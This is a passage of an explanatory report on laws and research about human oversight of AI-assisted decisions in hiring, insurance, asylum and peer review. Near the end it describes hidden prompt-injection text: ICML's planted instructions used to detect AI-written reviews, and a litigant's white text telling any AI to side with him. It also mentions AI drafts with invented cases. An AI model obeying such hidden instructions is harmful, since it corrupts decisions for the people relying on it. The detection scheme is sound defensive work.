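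Section 7001(e) of the regulations sets three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output. She must review and analyse both the output and any other information relevant to the decision. And she must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A recruiter who understands a ranking and could overrule it, but opens no applications, fails the second condition. She would probably also fail it if she read only the AI's score and summary, because both are output. Of the data protection rules, the Californian test comes closest to ownership of a judgment, because it requires her to have a basis for disagreeing as well as permission to do so. But it does not require her to read the whole source record, and it leaves open how much other information is enough.

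The regulator's earlier drafts covered much more. Its 2023 proposal included any system that facilitated human decision-making "in whole or in part", according to the National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November*. The November 2024 version covered technology that replaced human decisions or substantially facilitated them, meaning that the output was a key factor in a person's decision. That would have included a credit score that a loan officer relied on heavily. Mondaq's *Automated decision-making under the microscope* (2025) records that the agency's board dropped substantial facilitation from the final rules, which it approved on 24 July 2025.

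The final rules therefore do not cover a heavily used score if a qualified reviewer also looked at other information, but such a score may still count as the decision under the CJEU's ruling. A business that stays outside the Californian definition does not have to offer people an opt-out or explain how it used the technology. The regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, have until January 2027 to comply with this part. The regulations do not apply to government agencies.

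### Insurance denials reserved for a doctor

Some American states allow only a clinician to deny coverage for treatment on medical grounds. Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect after 30 June 2026, requires a health insurer's medical director to "individually review the denial" before the insurer denies a claim as not medically necessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". A second provision applies the same rule to prior authorisation, in which a doctor asks the insurer to approve treatment in advance.

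The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) presents the law as a ban on AI as the final decision-maker, but the enacted text never mentions AI. An earlier Arizona House version would have barred any use of AI to deny a claim and required a health care provider to review each claim individually. Under the enacted text, an AI may recommend a denial as long as the medical director does not rely on that recommendation alone. An advantage of the enacted text's broader wording is that it also stops a director from simply adopting a nurse's or contractor's recommendation.

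The final version requires the director to review the denial, while the earlier one required a review of the claim. A director could argue that reading the proposed reasons and an AI summary of the patient's history counts as reviewing the denial. A patient could reply that independent medical judgment requires looking at the medical evidence. The patient's reading seems better, but the statute would be stronger if it named the records the director must review.

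California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (2024), which is separate from the privacy regulations, does more to close this gap. It requires the clinician to be competent in the clinical issues involved and to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

Both laws apply to refusals, so an insurer can still let software approve claims. This division is sensible because a wrongful approval costs the insurer money, but a patient who is wrongly refused may go without treatment. Arizona also requires a licensed medical director to sign each denial of prior authorisation and explain it in writing, according to the Arizona Legislature's summary of the bill. A patient who challenges a denial therefore knows who signed it and the reason given.

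### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems, which include most systems intended for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment, eligibility for essential public benefits and the examination of asylum claims. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) says there is no human-in-the-loop exemption, so an institution can't avoid the label by adding a reviewer.

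Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Act links this bias particularly to systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, as upstream AI does.

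Awareness may not be enough. In the résumé-screening experiment, the AI sometimes influenced even people who thought its recommendations were poor. A provider could satisfy Article 14's wording with a warning on the screen, and the reviewer could read it and still start from the AI's assessment of the case. Article 14 does not require her to see the source record first.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the institution that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system assists in decisions about them. An EU asylum authority that used a high-risk summariser would therefore have to tell claimants, which the Home Office does not do.

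In *Deferring Accountability, Not Obligation*, law lecturer Bhavya Johari (2026) argues that the Act weakens oversight for asylum seekers in particular, and objects that Article 14(5) lets states waive a rule requiring two people to verify an output separately. But that rule covers only remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, so it would not have required two people to check an asylum summary.

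His complaint about delay is stronger. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety certification. In the meantime, as Johari points out, the EU's new Asylum Procedures Regulation does not require authorities to verify AI-generated content in an asylum file. The GDPR requires authorities to keep personal data accurate, but Johari notes that it does not require them to check in advance whether a model's training data represents the people whose claims the model will summarise. States must still examine claims properly before returning anyone to a place where they might face persecution, but a claimant may not know that there is a summary to challenge.

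Existing systems may have longer to comply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe an exemption for systems in use before 2 August 2026, the cutoff in the original Act. The exemption lasts until a system's design changes significantly, but public authorities must bring even these older systems into line by 2 August 2030.

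### What the laws require of the reviewer

The table compares the legal texts themselves and leaves out regulators' guidance.

| Law | Knowledge | Information beyond the AI's output | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Not specified, but involvement must be "meaningful" | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
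| California privacy regulations | How to interpret and use the output | Any other information relevant to the decision | To make or change the decision | Not specified |
| Arizona HB 2175 | The post of medical director | Enough to avoid relying solely on a recommendation | Independent medical judgment | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's limits and automation bias, with training | Not specified | To disregard or reverse the output | Not specified, though the deployer must give support |

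None of these laws sets a minimum review time, so a very quick sign-off can only serve as evidence against the reviewer, as it did in *Carrascalao*. A fixed minimum would be crude, since a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else, and some cases are simple. Still, a reviewer with 200 cases a day may have every power in the table but no practical chance to use them. The AI Act comes closest to addressing workload, through its requirement of support.

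### The exemption for preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) exempts an AI system with an Annex III use from the high-risk duties if the system does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. A system qualifies if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people, meaning it evaluates personal aspects such as their reliability or performance at work, never qualifies.

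The provider makes this assessment itself. If it finds that the exemption applies, it must document why and register the system, but Articles 14 and 26 no longer apply. Regulators can overrule the assessment and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. The guidelines are not binding. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (*Draft high-risk guidelines*, 2026).

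A tool that ranks job candidates does not qualify for the exemption under the draft. Scoring or ranking material, or even labelling it "useful" or "less useful", goes beyond a narrow procedural task. A system that produces a specific evaluation of a case does not count as preparatory either, because it has too much influence on what follows. Ranking candidates by their likely performance is also profiling, which rules out the exemption however the employer uses the list.

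An AI that summarises asylum interviews is harder to classify. It could count as preparatory because it runs before the caseworker's assessment and recommends no outcome. The Act's recitals, which explain the purpose of its articles, mention indexing, searching and text processing as preparatory tasks, and a provider could argue that summarising is a form of text processing.

The examples in the European Commission's draft suggest the opposite. A tool that supplies a benefits official with relevant legal provisions may be preparatory, because it offers general information and doesn't analyse the concrete case, whereas a summary is about the concrete case. Software that sorts visa documents into folders may qualify as performing a narrow procedural task, but not if it filters out or hides documents or marks some as less useful. A summary that omits the police's refusal to take a statement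 leaves the file unchanged, but it similarly affects what the caseworker sees first.

The draft also requires providers to interpret the exemption narrowly, and the recitals limit preparatory tasks to those with very little possible effect on the later assessment. A summary that caseworkers read before deciding therefore probably does not qualify. The provider's best reply would be that caseworkers must also read the full transcript. The draft accepts that the type of human involvement can help show that a task is preparatory, although it can't exempt a system by itself. But a provider that markets the tool as saving reading time would find this argument hard to make.

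Small changes in design could affect the answer. If the summary adds that the claimant's account is inconsistent, the tool has begun to evaluate her evidence. The index that the barristers advising Open Rights Group proposed is much easier to defend as preparatory.

A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by dividing one system into harmless-looking parts. If a summariser feeds a scoring model and their joint output materially influences decisions, the draft treats them as one high-risk system. Freshfields, a law firm, reads the draft as excluding only components that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. An agency that adapts a general-purpose model to summarise asylum interviews may take on the provider's obligations, including classifying the tool.

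The order of work matters here too, because the exemption for improving finished human work covers software that flags errors or contradictions in a completed decision, provided it does not produce a materially different result. A tool like the one that commented on reviewers' finished reviews at ICLR would fit this description well. In the earlier disability example, an AI that recommends refusal after the reviewer has found for the claimant would not fit it, even though the reviewer decided first. An institution that wants lighter regulation therefore has some reason to use AI to check reasoning after a decision, and not to propose outcomes.

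### AI that prepares the file without scoring it

Outside the AI Act, most of these laws have little bearing on a summary that contains no score or recommendation. The CJEU's reasoning depends on reviewers following an output, and a neutral summary gives them no outcome to follow. The summary can still change a decision by omitting one fact, but an override rate would not show that influence.

UK law might cover a caseworker who reads only the AI summary. A claimant could argue that the caseworker's involvement was not meaningful, because the AI had selected every fact she considered. The Home Office could answer that she still weighed those facts and took the decision herself, which is what the statutory wording concerns. California's test would help the claimant more, because it requires a reviewer to analyse relevant information besides the output, but it doesn't bind public authorities.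 In Arizona, a patient would have to show that a summary works as a recommendation, or argue that reading only a summary is not independent judgment.

The AI Act can apply to an AI summary without proof that the summary changed any particular decision, but only for the uses the Act lists. These include asylum and recruitment, but not research grants or peer review of scientific papers. The entry for health insurance covers risk assessment and pricing but does not mention claims, so it may not cover an AI that prepares a treatment claim for refusal.

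The filter at the "la Caixa" Foundation shows how a tool can fall outside both provisions. Its flag can lead to a rejection that also keeps a researcher from leading a proposal the next year, which could well count as a significant effect under the GDPR. But the Foundation's evaluators rescued more than a third of the flagged proposals in the first live round, so it would be hard to argue that the flag decided the outcome in almost all cases. The AI Act's list doesn't include research funding. A researcher may therefore have no right under either provision to learn how the model assessed her proposal, although the GDPR's general rules on personal data would still apply.

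### Whether oversight rules do any good

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argues that rules of this kind can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. The evidence suggests that people do this badly, often deferring to bad advice and overriding good advice.

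In Green's view, an oversight rule then legitimises the system. The agency and the vendor can both defend a flawed tool by pointing to the official who checks it. When the tool harms someone, the blame falls on a front-line worker who had little chance of preventing the harm. He argues that the agency should instead have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a say on whether to adopt the algorithm.

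The data protection laws strengthen his argument because they give institutions an incentive to have a reviewer. An employer that has a recruiter review the ranking before it sends rejection letters may avoid the rules on automated decisions. If the recruiter accepts nearly every ranking, applicants could lose the protection of those rules and gain very little from her review.

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the rules at least create duties and evidence. A regulator can ask employers to demonstrate meaningful human involvement and find that they have none, as the ICO did. A named medical director has to put reasons in writing, and the AI Act's logs will help an investigator reconstruct what information an overseer had. Without a legal standard, a rejected applicant would have to prove that the decision was wrong, which is much harder than proving that nobody with authority considered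 it.

This reply is convincing only where the duty is specific enough for an outsider to check. Software can record whether a Californian recruiter opened an application. It is much harder to establish whether an EU overseer was "aware" of automation bias, and a training certificate would not settle it. Green's proposal would also require a test showing that reviewers catch the AI's mistakes, which these laws do not. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies and some others to describe their oversight measures before they first use most Annex III systems, but it does not require them to test whether those measures work.

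## Who is named as responsible and what a signature attests

An institution that has to show human involvement usually produces a name and a signature. The signature establishes who will answer a complaint, but that person's ability to answer it depends on which of the choices behind the decision they made. When an AI filters and summarises the cases before the signer sees them, other people have already made several of those choices.

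### Two owners for one outcome

In the earlier example, the funder's AI passed 2,000 of 10,000 applications to reviewers. If a reviewer thought the budget in one of those 2,000 was unrealistic, the applicant can ask her why. She read the application, so she can point to the relevant page, defend her view or admit a mistake. She is the decision owner, the named person who answers for the decision in an individual case.

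An applicant among the other 8,000 has nobody like that to ask. The system owner, who set the threshold and the model's instructions, can explain why he passed 2,000 applications and not 3,000, but not what was wrong with this applicant's proposal, because no person decided that anything was wrong with it.

The responsibilities of the reviewer and the system owner overlap when a summary leaves out a decisive fact. The reviewer is responsible for not opening the source record if her job required it and gave her the time. The system owner is responsible for giving her a summariser that omits such facts, and has a duty to know how often it does so. If the institution names only the reviewer, she becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame for a system she barely controlled. If it names only the system owner, a claimant has no one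 to ask why an official disbelieved her.

A technology manager appointed as system owner seldom controls the threshold, which is a policy about whom to turn away, or the daily caseload, which determines whether reviewers can read what they sign. If he can't move the threshold, pause the tool or reduce the caseload, he is, like the reviewer, answering for things he has no power to change.

### How three governments assign the roles

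*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued by the White House budget director, sets the rules for US federal agencies. Agencies have extra duties when they use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Before using such AI, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. A colleague who took no part in developing the AI reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk receives the reviewer's comments and signs.

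A system owner's signature attests that a named official was given the objections and went ahead. Vought encourages agencies to pick officials accountable for the programme's results, which addresses the problem of technology managers who lack power.

An agency's chief AI officer is also responsible for exceptions, and can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power and must recertify each waiver every year. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and its justification.

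The phrase "principal basis" is the weak point. Adding a reviewer does not by itself take an AI out of the high-impact category, but an agency could argue that a summary is not a principal basis for a decision because the officer also has the full file. That would be true only if she reads the file.

Canada's rules have a wider scope, covering any system that supports an administrative decision at any point in the process, even when an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives responsibility to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, a senior civil servant, unless the head of the department names someone else. That official must complete an impact assessment and publish the results before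 the system goes live. The Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that the same official also sign a report confirming that the system complies.

The current version of the Australian Government's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025. APS Academy, which trains Australian public servants, lists two roles under the policy: senior accountable officials, who implement it across an agency, and an accountable use case owner for each AI use it covers. Under the government's *Standard for accountability*, the owner of a high-risk use should be able to identify and manage its risks, though other suitable staff can carry out the owner's tasks. Agencies must record the owners in an internal register.

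Australia's Digital Transformation Agency names a system owner for each of its own computer systems and an executive sponsor for each AI use, and makes them jointly responsible for safe implementation. Each could assume that the other has checked, but an auditor knows which two people to question.

All these arrangements mainly concern system owners. They give an auditor someone to question about a threshold, but they leave open whether someone named in a register does the job more carefully.

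### Whether accountability makes people more careful

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students did a simulated flying task with a computer aid that monitored the instruments. The aid sometimes missed an event or gave a wrong instruction, but the students could check it against the instruments. The researchers told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance, and others the accuracy of their decisions, the speed of their responses or their skill at a tracking task. The rest were not accountable for anything.

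Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors caused by relying on the aid. Those accountable for speed or tracking did not show the same benefit. The effect of accountability therefore depends on what people expect to answer for. A caseworker whose manager asks only how many files she closed resembles the students who had to justify their speed.

Professional pilots reacted differently in an earlier experiment by the same group (Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick, 1998). Telling the 25 pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. But the pilots who reported feeling accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers had not assigned that feeling, so careful pilots may just tend to feel more responsible. Either way, a new signature line may do little to change how experienced staff work, whether or not they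 already take responsibility.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999). They concluded that accountability is most likely to produce effortful, self-critical thinking when people learn about it before they form an opinion. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their judgment. People should not know the audience's own view, because they tend to drift towards it if they do. If they learn of the audience only after committing themselves, they tend to defend what they have already done. Accountability can even make some errors worse, for example by leading people to give weight to irrelevant details to show that they considered everything.

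A typical sign-off fails several of these conditions. The box comes at the end of the form, after the reviewer has decided. If the AI has recommended refusal, she may take this for the institution's view and conclude that agreeing is safe. An institution could do better by telling reviewers at the start that a knowledgeable colleague, who won't have seen the AI's output, will ask them to explain a few randomly chosen decisions.

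The flying experiments did not involve language models, and checking was easier in them. A student could check an instrument at a glance, but a reviewer has to read the transcript to check a summary for omissions. Accountability may make her want to read it, but she also needs an hour to do so.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS designed a 2026 experiment on guidance for reviewers who use a language model. Some volunteer reviewers get little guidance and others get more structured guidance, and the conference logs everything they type and the model's replies. Senior reviewers then assess the reviews without knowing which group wrote them. Because the logs contain no identities, the experiment can't show how reviewers would use the model if they expected to answer for it by name.

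Accounting provides evidence from outside the laboratory, because several countries now identify the partner who leads a company's audit. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li (2013) found fewer signs of manipulated earnings, more qualified audit reports and higher audit fees after the UK required partners to sign in their own names. Allen Blay and colleagues (2014) found no improvement in audit quality after a similar rule in the Netherlands. In the United States, where firms disclose the partner's name in a regulatory filing, Lauren Cunningham and colleagues (2019) found little evidence of an effect. Naming the person responsible can help, but these studies don't show that it does so reliably.

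### What engineers, auditors and lawyers certify

Older professions have had to settle what a signature means when other people, or machines, did much of the work.

| Signature | What the signer must have done | What the record contains | What can follow if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| US engineer's seal | Controlled and personally supervised the design | Seal, signature and date on the documents | Loss of licence, lawsuits |
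| UK audit partner's signature | Directed the team and reviewed its significant judgments | Who did each piece of work, who reviewed it and when | Fines, a ban, prosecution for knowing or reckless falsehood |
| US lawyer's signature under Rule 26(g) | Made a reasonable inquiry | A signed disclosure, request or response | Court sanctions, such as paying the other side's costs |

American states let an engineer seal only work done under her "responsible charge", which generally means direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that reviewing finished drawings, without involvement in the design, is not enough. By that standard, a reviewer who only read a finished AI draft could not sign it.

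In 1981 two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel, killing 114 people, and the case that followed tested how much an engineer is responsible for when he seals a set of plans. The steel fabricator had replaced single hanger rods with pairs, which doubled the load on a critical connection, and the engineering firm approved the fabricator's drawings. Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural plans, argued that engineers customarily left the design of such connections to fabricators. A Missouri appeal court upheld the loss of his licence in 1988, so he remained responsible for the work even though he could give it to others.

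An audit partner cannot check every invoice in a large company. Under auditing standards, she should instead concentrate on the difficult judgments and, before signing, satisfy herself that she was involved enough throughout the audit. Her file is supposed to prove this, but it can be fabricated. In 2022 the UK accounting regulator fined KPMG £14.4 million because staff had given inspectors false documents, some created after the audit to look like part of the original work. A sign-off record is much stronger evidence when software dates each entry and nobody can change the entries later.

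Under Rule 26(g) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a response to a document request in a lawsuit certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the response follows the rules and has no improper purpose. If a lawyer certifies falsely without substantial justification, the judge must impose a sanction. In *Da Silva Moore*, an early case on software-assisted review, the plaintiffs objected that no lawyer could certify that the documents produced this way were complete. Judge Peck answered that the rule requires certification of completeness only for the initial disclosures the parties make without being asked.

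Each standard suits a different signer. An official who refuses an asylum claim should meet a standard like the engineer's, because her signature is supposed to mean that she formed the judgment. The lawyer's standard fits a system owner, who can't read 8,000 discarded applications but can certify that he tested the filter properly. A manager who signs for a team of reviewers is closest to the audit partner.

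The comparison with the professions is limited because engineers, auditors and lawyers answer to an outside body that can end their careers, which gives them a strong reason to refuse an employer who wants a quick signature. A caseworker usually answers only to the department that sets her targets.

### Signatures without a judgment behind them

Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) that the insurer's software checked each claim against a list of tests and procedures the company considered acceptable for the diagnosis. Company doctors then signed denials for the mismatches in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 5,000 hours if they had spent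 one minute per claim. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that he could submit 50 denials in ten seconds without opening a file.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It maintained that the system was simple sorting software and not AI, that it sped up payment for routine claims, and that it denied nobody care, because the review happened after treatment. These are fair points about the software and the harm, although a patient can still end up with the bill. They do not explain why doctors signed the denials, which implied that a doctor had considered the patient. If a mismatch between two codes needs no medical judgment, Cigna could have issued the denials in the name of the executive who wrote the list and let patients challenge the list.

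A form can discourage judgment more subtly, by making a recommendation easier to accept than to reject. The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend cases for action, including enforcement. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about it, and *The Guardian* reported in 2024 that officials who reject a recommendation must explain why in writing, while those who accept one need only click a button and confirm that they have updated the case elsewhere. The Home Office described IPIC as a rules-based workflow tool and said that a caseworker reviews every recommendation.

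The department has a reasonable motive for requiring reasons only when officials reject a recommendation, since those explanations help managers find the tool's faults. But the rule makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. It also lets officials infer which answer the department expects, and Lerner and Tetlock found that people conform when they know this. When an official agrees with the tool, the file contains no reasons, so a person who challenges the decision has nothing to examine. The department could ask for one sentence of reasons in either case.

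A reviewer can exercise real judgment and still have her name on the wrong document. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back*, describes a Florida appeal, *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*. A lawyer told the court that he had found invented cases in an AI-written draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. By his account, he did the checking that people usually ask of lawyers who use AI, but the court still received the uncorrected draft.

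Hopkins, who works in the UK public sector, recommends tying each approval to a specific version, so anyone can see if the file changed later. Software can do this by computing a short fingerprint of the file when the reviewer signs, then refusing to send any file with a different fingerprint. This check would have stopped the wrong draft from being sent in Florida. In the Kansas City case, it would have shown that the connection had changed since the original drawings, but not that the change was dangerous.

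Another of his cases, *Arbuckle v Tanner*, involved a false signature. AI-generated court transcripts appeared to carry a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature, though she had not prepared them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber. Reading the original document carefully would not have revealed that she had never signed it.

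### How output targets undercut the signer

*An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the UK's independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, examined the conditions in which Home Office staff sign asylum decisions. Between June and December 2025, inspectors surveyed staff, interviewed them at several decision-making units and read 102 case files. The Home Office had not yet rolled out its interview summary tool to caseworkers, and only 6 of the 252 decision-makers who answered the survey question about the tool had used it. The problems the inspectors found therefore existed before the rollout.

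The Home Office wants at least 75% of decisions to earn one of the top two quality grades, but none of its main units was meeting that target. In the year to October 2025, inspectors calculated that 54% of sampled decisions earned one of those grades, while the Home Office's own figure was 62%, and they could not reconcile the two. An unsatisfactory grade doesn't necessarily mean the result was wrong. Assessors put only 6% of the sampled decisions in the lowest grade, which is mainly for outcomes that were probably wrong. But a smaller exercise found that 37 of 47 sampled grants of asylum had too little evidence behind them, so haste produces grants as well as refusals.

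Managers raised the productivity targets in July 2025 and made no equivalent change on quality. In the survey, 84% of decision-makers believed that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, 2% said quality and 11% both. Only about a quarter reported regularly meeting their targets. People with grievances may have been more likely to respond, and senior managers told inspectors that they valued quantity and quality equally. Still, the department was holding staff to account for speed much more firmly than for accuracy, and in Skitka's experiment that kind of accountability did little to reduce automation bias.

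Time pressure also damaged the evidence. The standard interview was supposed to last two hours, with an optional extension, and over three quarters of respondents disagreed that this was long enough. Inspectors read files in which the interviewer had asked the applicant to keep her answers short, and others in which important facts went unexplored. The Home Office replied that in November 2024 it had introduced a more flexible model that allows up to three hours where necessary. If an interviewer cuts a claimant off, the missing fact never enters the transcript, so a reviewer who reads every page before signing will not find it.

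Several teams shared responsibility for quality, and inspectors struggled to establish who was accountable to whom. Tuckett suggests that the department consider having a senior civil servant lead on quality. Naming a system owner here would be worthwhile only if that person were responsible for the productivity targets as well as the software.

The department bars Microsoft's Copilot from asylum interviews and decisions, but inspectors found evidence that some decision-makers had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in both interviews and decision letters. Managers told the inspectors that they had dealt with these instances. Tuckett does not report how many there were or what the staff had asked the tools to do. An official may have asked a tool to improve her grammar, or she may have signed a letter giving reasons that were never her own. The letter would look much the same in either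 case, so some institutions now try to detect the use of AI itself.

### What the ICML penalties show about ownership

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave its 2026 reviewers two sets of rules. Policy A prohibited language models altogether. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but banned "delegation of judgement and critique". A Policy B reviewer could ask a model to explain a concept, but not to summarise the paper, list its weaknesses or suggest questions for the authors. Reviewers under both policies had to read the whole main text and were fully responsible for everything in their reviews.

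The sample workflow for Policy B is close to human-first review. The reviewer reads the paper, leaves the AI tool, writes her own summary, judgment and three main reasons, and only then returns to the model for help with wording. Others are more relaxed about AI summaries. Chakravorti, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, interviewed 14 senior organisers of AI and human-computer interaction conferences and analysed 448 social media posts. They found broad agreement that people should judge novelty, contribution and acceptance. But many of the posts that drew a line between acceptable and unacceptable uses treated summarising as harmless support. ICML's stricter rule is better if omissions from a summary can shape the judgment, as they can in asylum interviews.

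To enforce Policy A, the organisers hid text in each paper's PDF instructing any language model that read it to include two phrases, drawn at random from a list of 170,000, in its review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews, contained the phrases in a way that showed AI use. A person checked each of these reviews. The organisers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 1 in 10,000.

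ICML requires a qualified reviewer to be nominated for each submitted paper, and it rejected the paper without further review if that reviewer had broken Policy A. It rejected 497 papers this way, about 2% of submissions, because of violations by 398 reviewers. It also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because AI had written more than half of their reviews.

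Agarwal and colleagues add that they are not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. Their evidence shows that these reviewers broke a promise to work without AI, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they owned their judgments. A reviewer might have read the paper closely, decided to reject it for good reasons, and then given the PDF to a model to save an hour of writing. She could defend that judgment. But she submitted a review containing two odd phrases, which suggests that she didn't read the review very closely before taking responsibility for it.

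A clean result proves even less. The organisers concede that the trick is easy to evade and mainly catches people who paste a model's output straight into the form. It would miss a reviewer who paraphrased the model's opinion, or one who skimmed the abstract and wrote three careless paragraphs without help. To find out whether a reviewer owns a judgment, an organiser would have to ask her to explain it and respond to an objection. This would be slow for a few hundred reviews, but the conference could do it before imposing its heaviest penalty.

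That penalty also fell on co-authors who had signed nothing. They lost their papers because of a colleague's conduct in reviewing someone else's work. This probably deters misconduct, since co-authors will press one another to behave, but it departs from the principle that people are responsible only for what they could control.

For 2026, ICLR, which had tested AI comments on finished reviews, allows reviewers to use language models if they declare it. Reviewers remain responsible for the output. The policy gives honest reviewers no reason to hide their use of AI, but it relies on their honesty, and a declaration that a reviewer "used AI" is of little help unless it specifies what for.

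Hidden text can also work against reviewers. In another of Hopkins's cases, *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, a man representing himself hid white text in his court filings that told any AI reading them to agree with him. The text had no effect because the court was not using AI to decide the matter. If a judge had relied on a model's summary of those filings, she would have signed a decision influenced by instructions she couldn't see.

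### A model sign-off record

A signature proves more when the form requires details that only someone who has done the work can supply. An article on Mondaq points out that an approval record may show that someone approved without showing what information she had, whether she assessed it independently or why she agreed. The record below includes all three, with entries from the earlier invented disability benefit claim.

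| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision and version | Award, letter version 3, signed 14:20 on 6 May |
| What I read | Claim form, all medical letters and test results; not the 2019 correspondence about his address |
| What the AI supplied, and when I saw it | Recommendation to refuse, citing page 31; seen after I recorded my finding |
| My reasons | He cannot walk 50 metres without stopping (physiotherapist's letter, page 14) |
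| Strongest evidence against my decision | Hospital note that he walks to the shop daily (page 31); the same note records that he rests twice |
| Could I have refused to sign, or returned the case? | Yes; I had time to read the evidence and did not need to return it |

Software should fill in the version, the time and the AI's contribution, since it logs them exactly. The reviewer should write the rest herself, in a few words, and the form should be the same length whether or not she agrees with the AI. The entry on contrary evidence is the hardest to complete without reading the file, but it is also the one a hurried reviewer is most likely to ask a model to write, so a manager should occasionally ask her about it in person.

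The reviewer who signs should be able to leave parts of the file unread if she says which parts. A form that accepts only "I have read everything" encourages anyone with a 600-page file to answer falsely. A court also need not accept that statement as proof, as in the stockyard cases.

The system owner should sign his own record before launch and again whenever something important changes. It should give the threshold, the current model and instructions, the latest error rates for summaries and discarded cases, the number of cases each reviewer must finish in a day, and the name of the person who can switch the tool off. If a reviewer answers "no" to the last question on her form, her signature should not count as a decision. The case should go to someone with the time and authority to decide it, and the system owner should record what he did about the cause.

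## Training reviewers to judge independently

Reviewers who have the time and authority to disagree can still miss errors, so institutions usually give them some training before they start using an AI tool. The training can teach reviewers how the tool fails, such as by leaving details out of summaries. It can also give them practice in catching those failures in realistic cases, or maintain their skill at judging cases without the tool. These aims are quite different, and a caseworker who gets full marks in a quiz about omissions could still fail to notice that a summary leaves out the claimant's visit to the police.

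### Warnings and courses

Warning people that an AI can make mistakes takes almost no effort and helps somewhat. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked participants to classify invented tissue samples as diseased or healthy, depending on whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI advised them on 60 samples and consistently made the same kind of mistake. Participants then classified 25 more samples alone, which showed whether they had picked up the AI's bias.

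In the first experiment, with 175 students, some learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. Both figures describe the same accuracy, but students who learned the error rate followed fewer of the AI's errors and picked up less of its bias. In a second experiment, a general warning about AI errors also reduced the bias that people carried over.

A third experiment added a group who worked without the AI. The warning again helped somewhat, but people with AI support still made more errors than people without it. The task was easy to do well alone, so this AI could help little. The benefits of a more useful tool might have outweighed the errors it caused.

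People with longer training can still be misled by AI errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those with error-free suggestions. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

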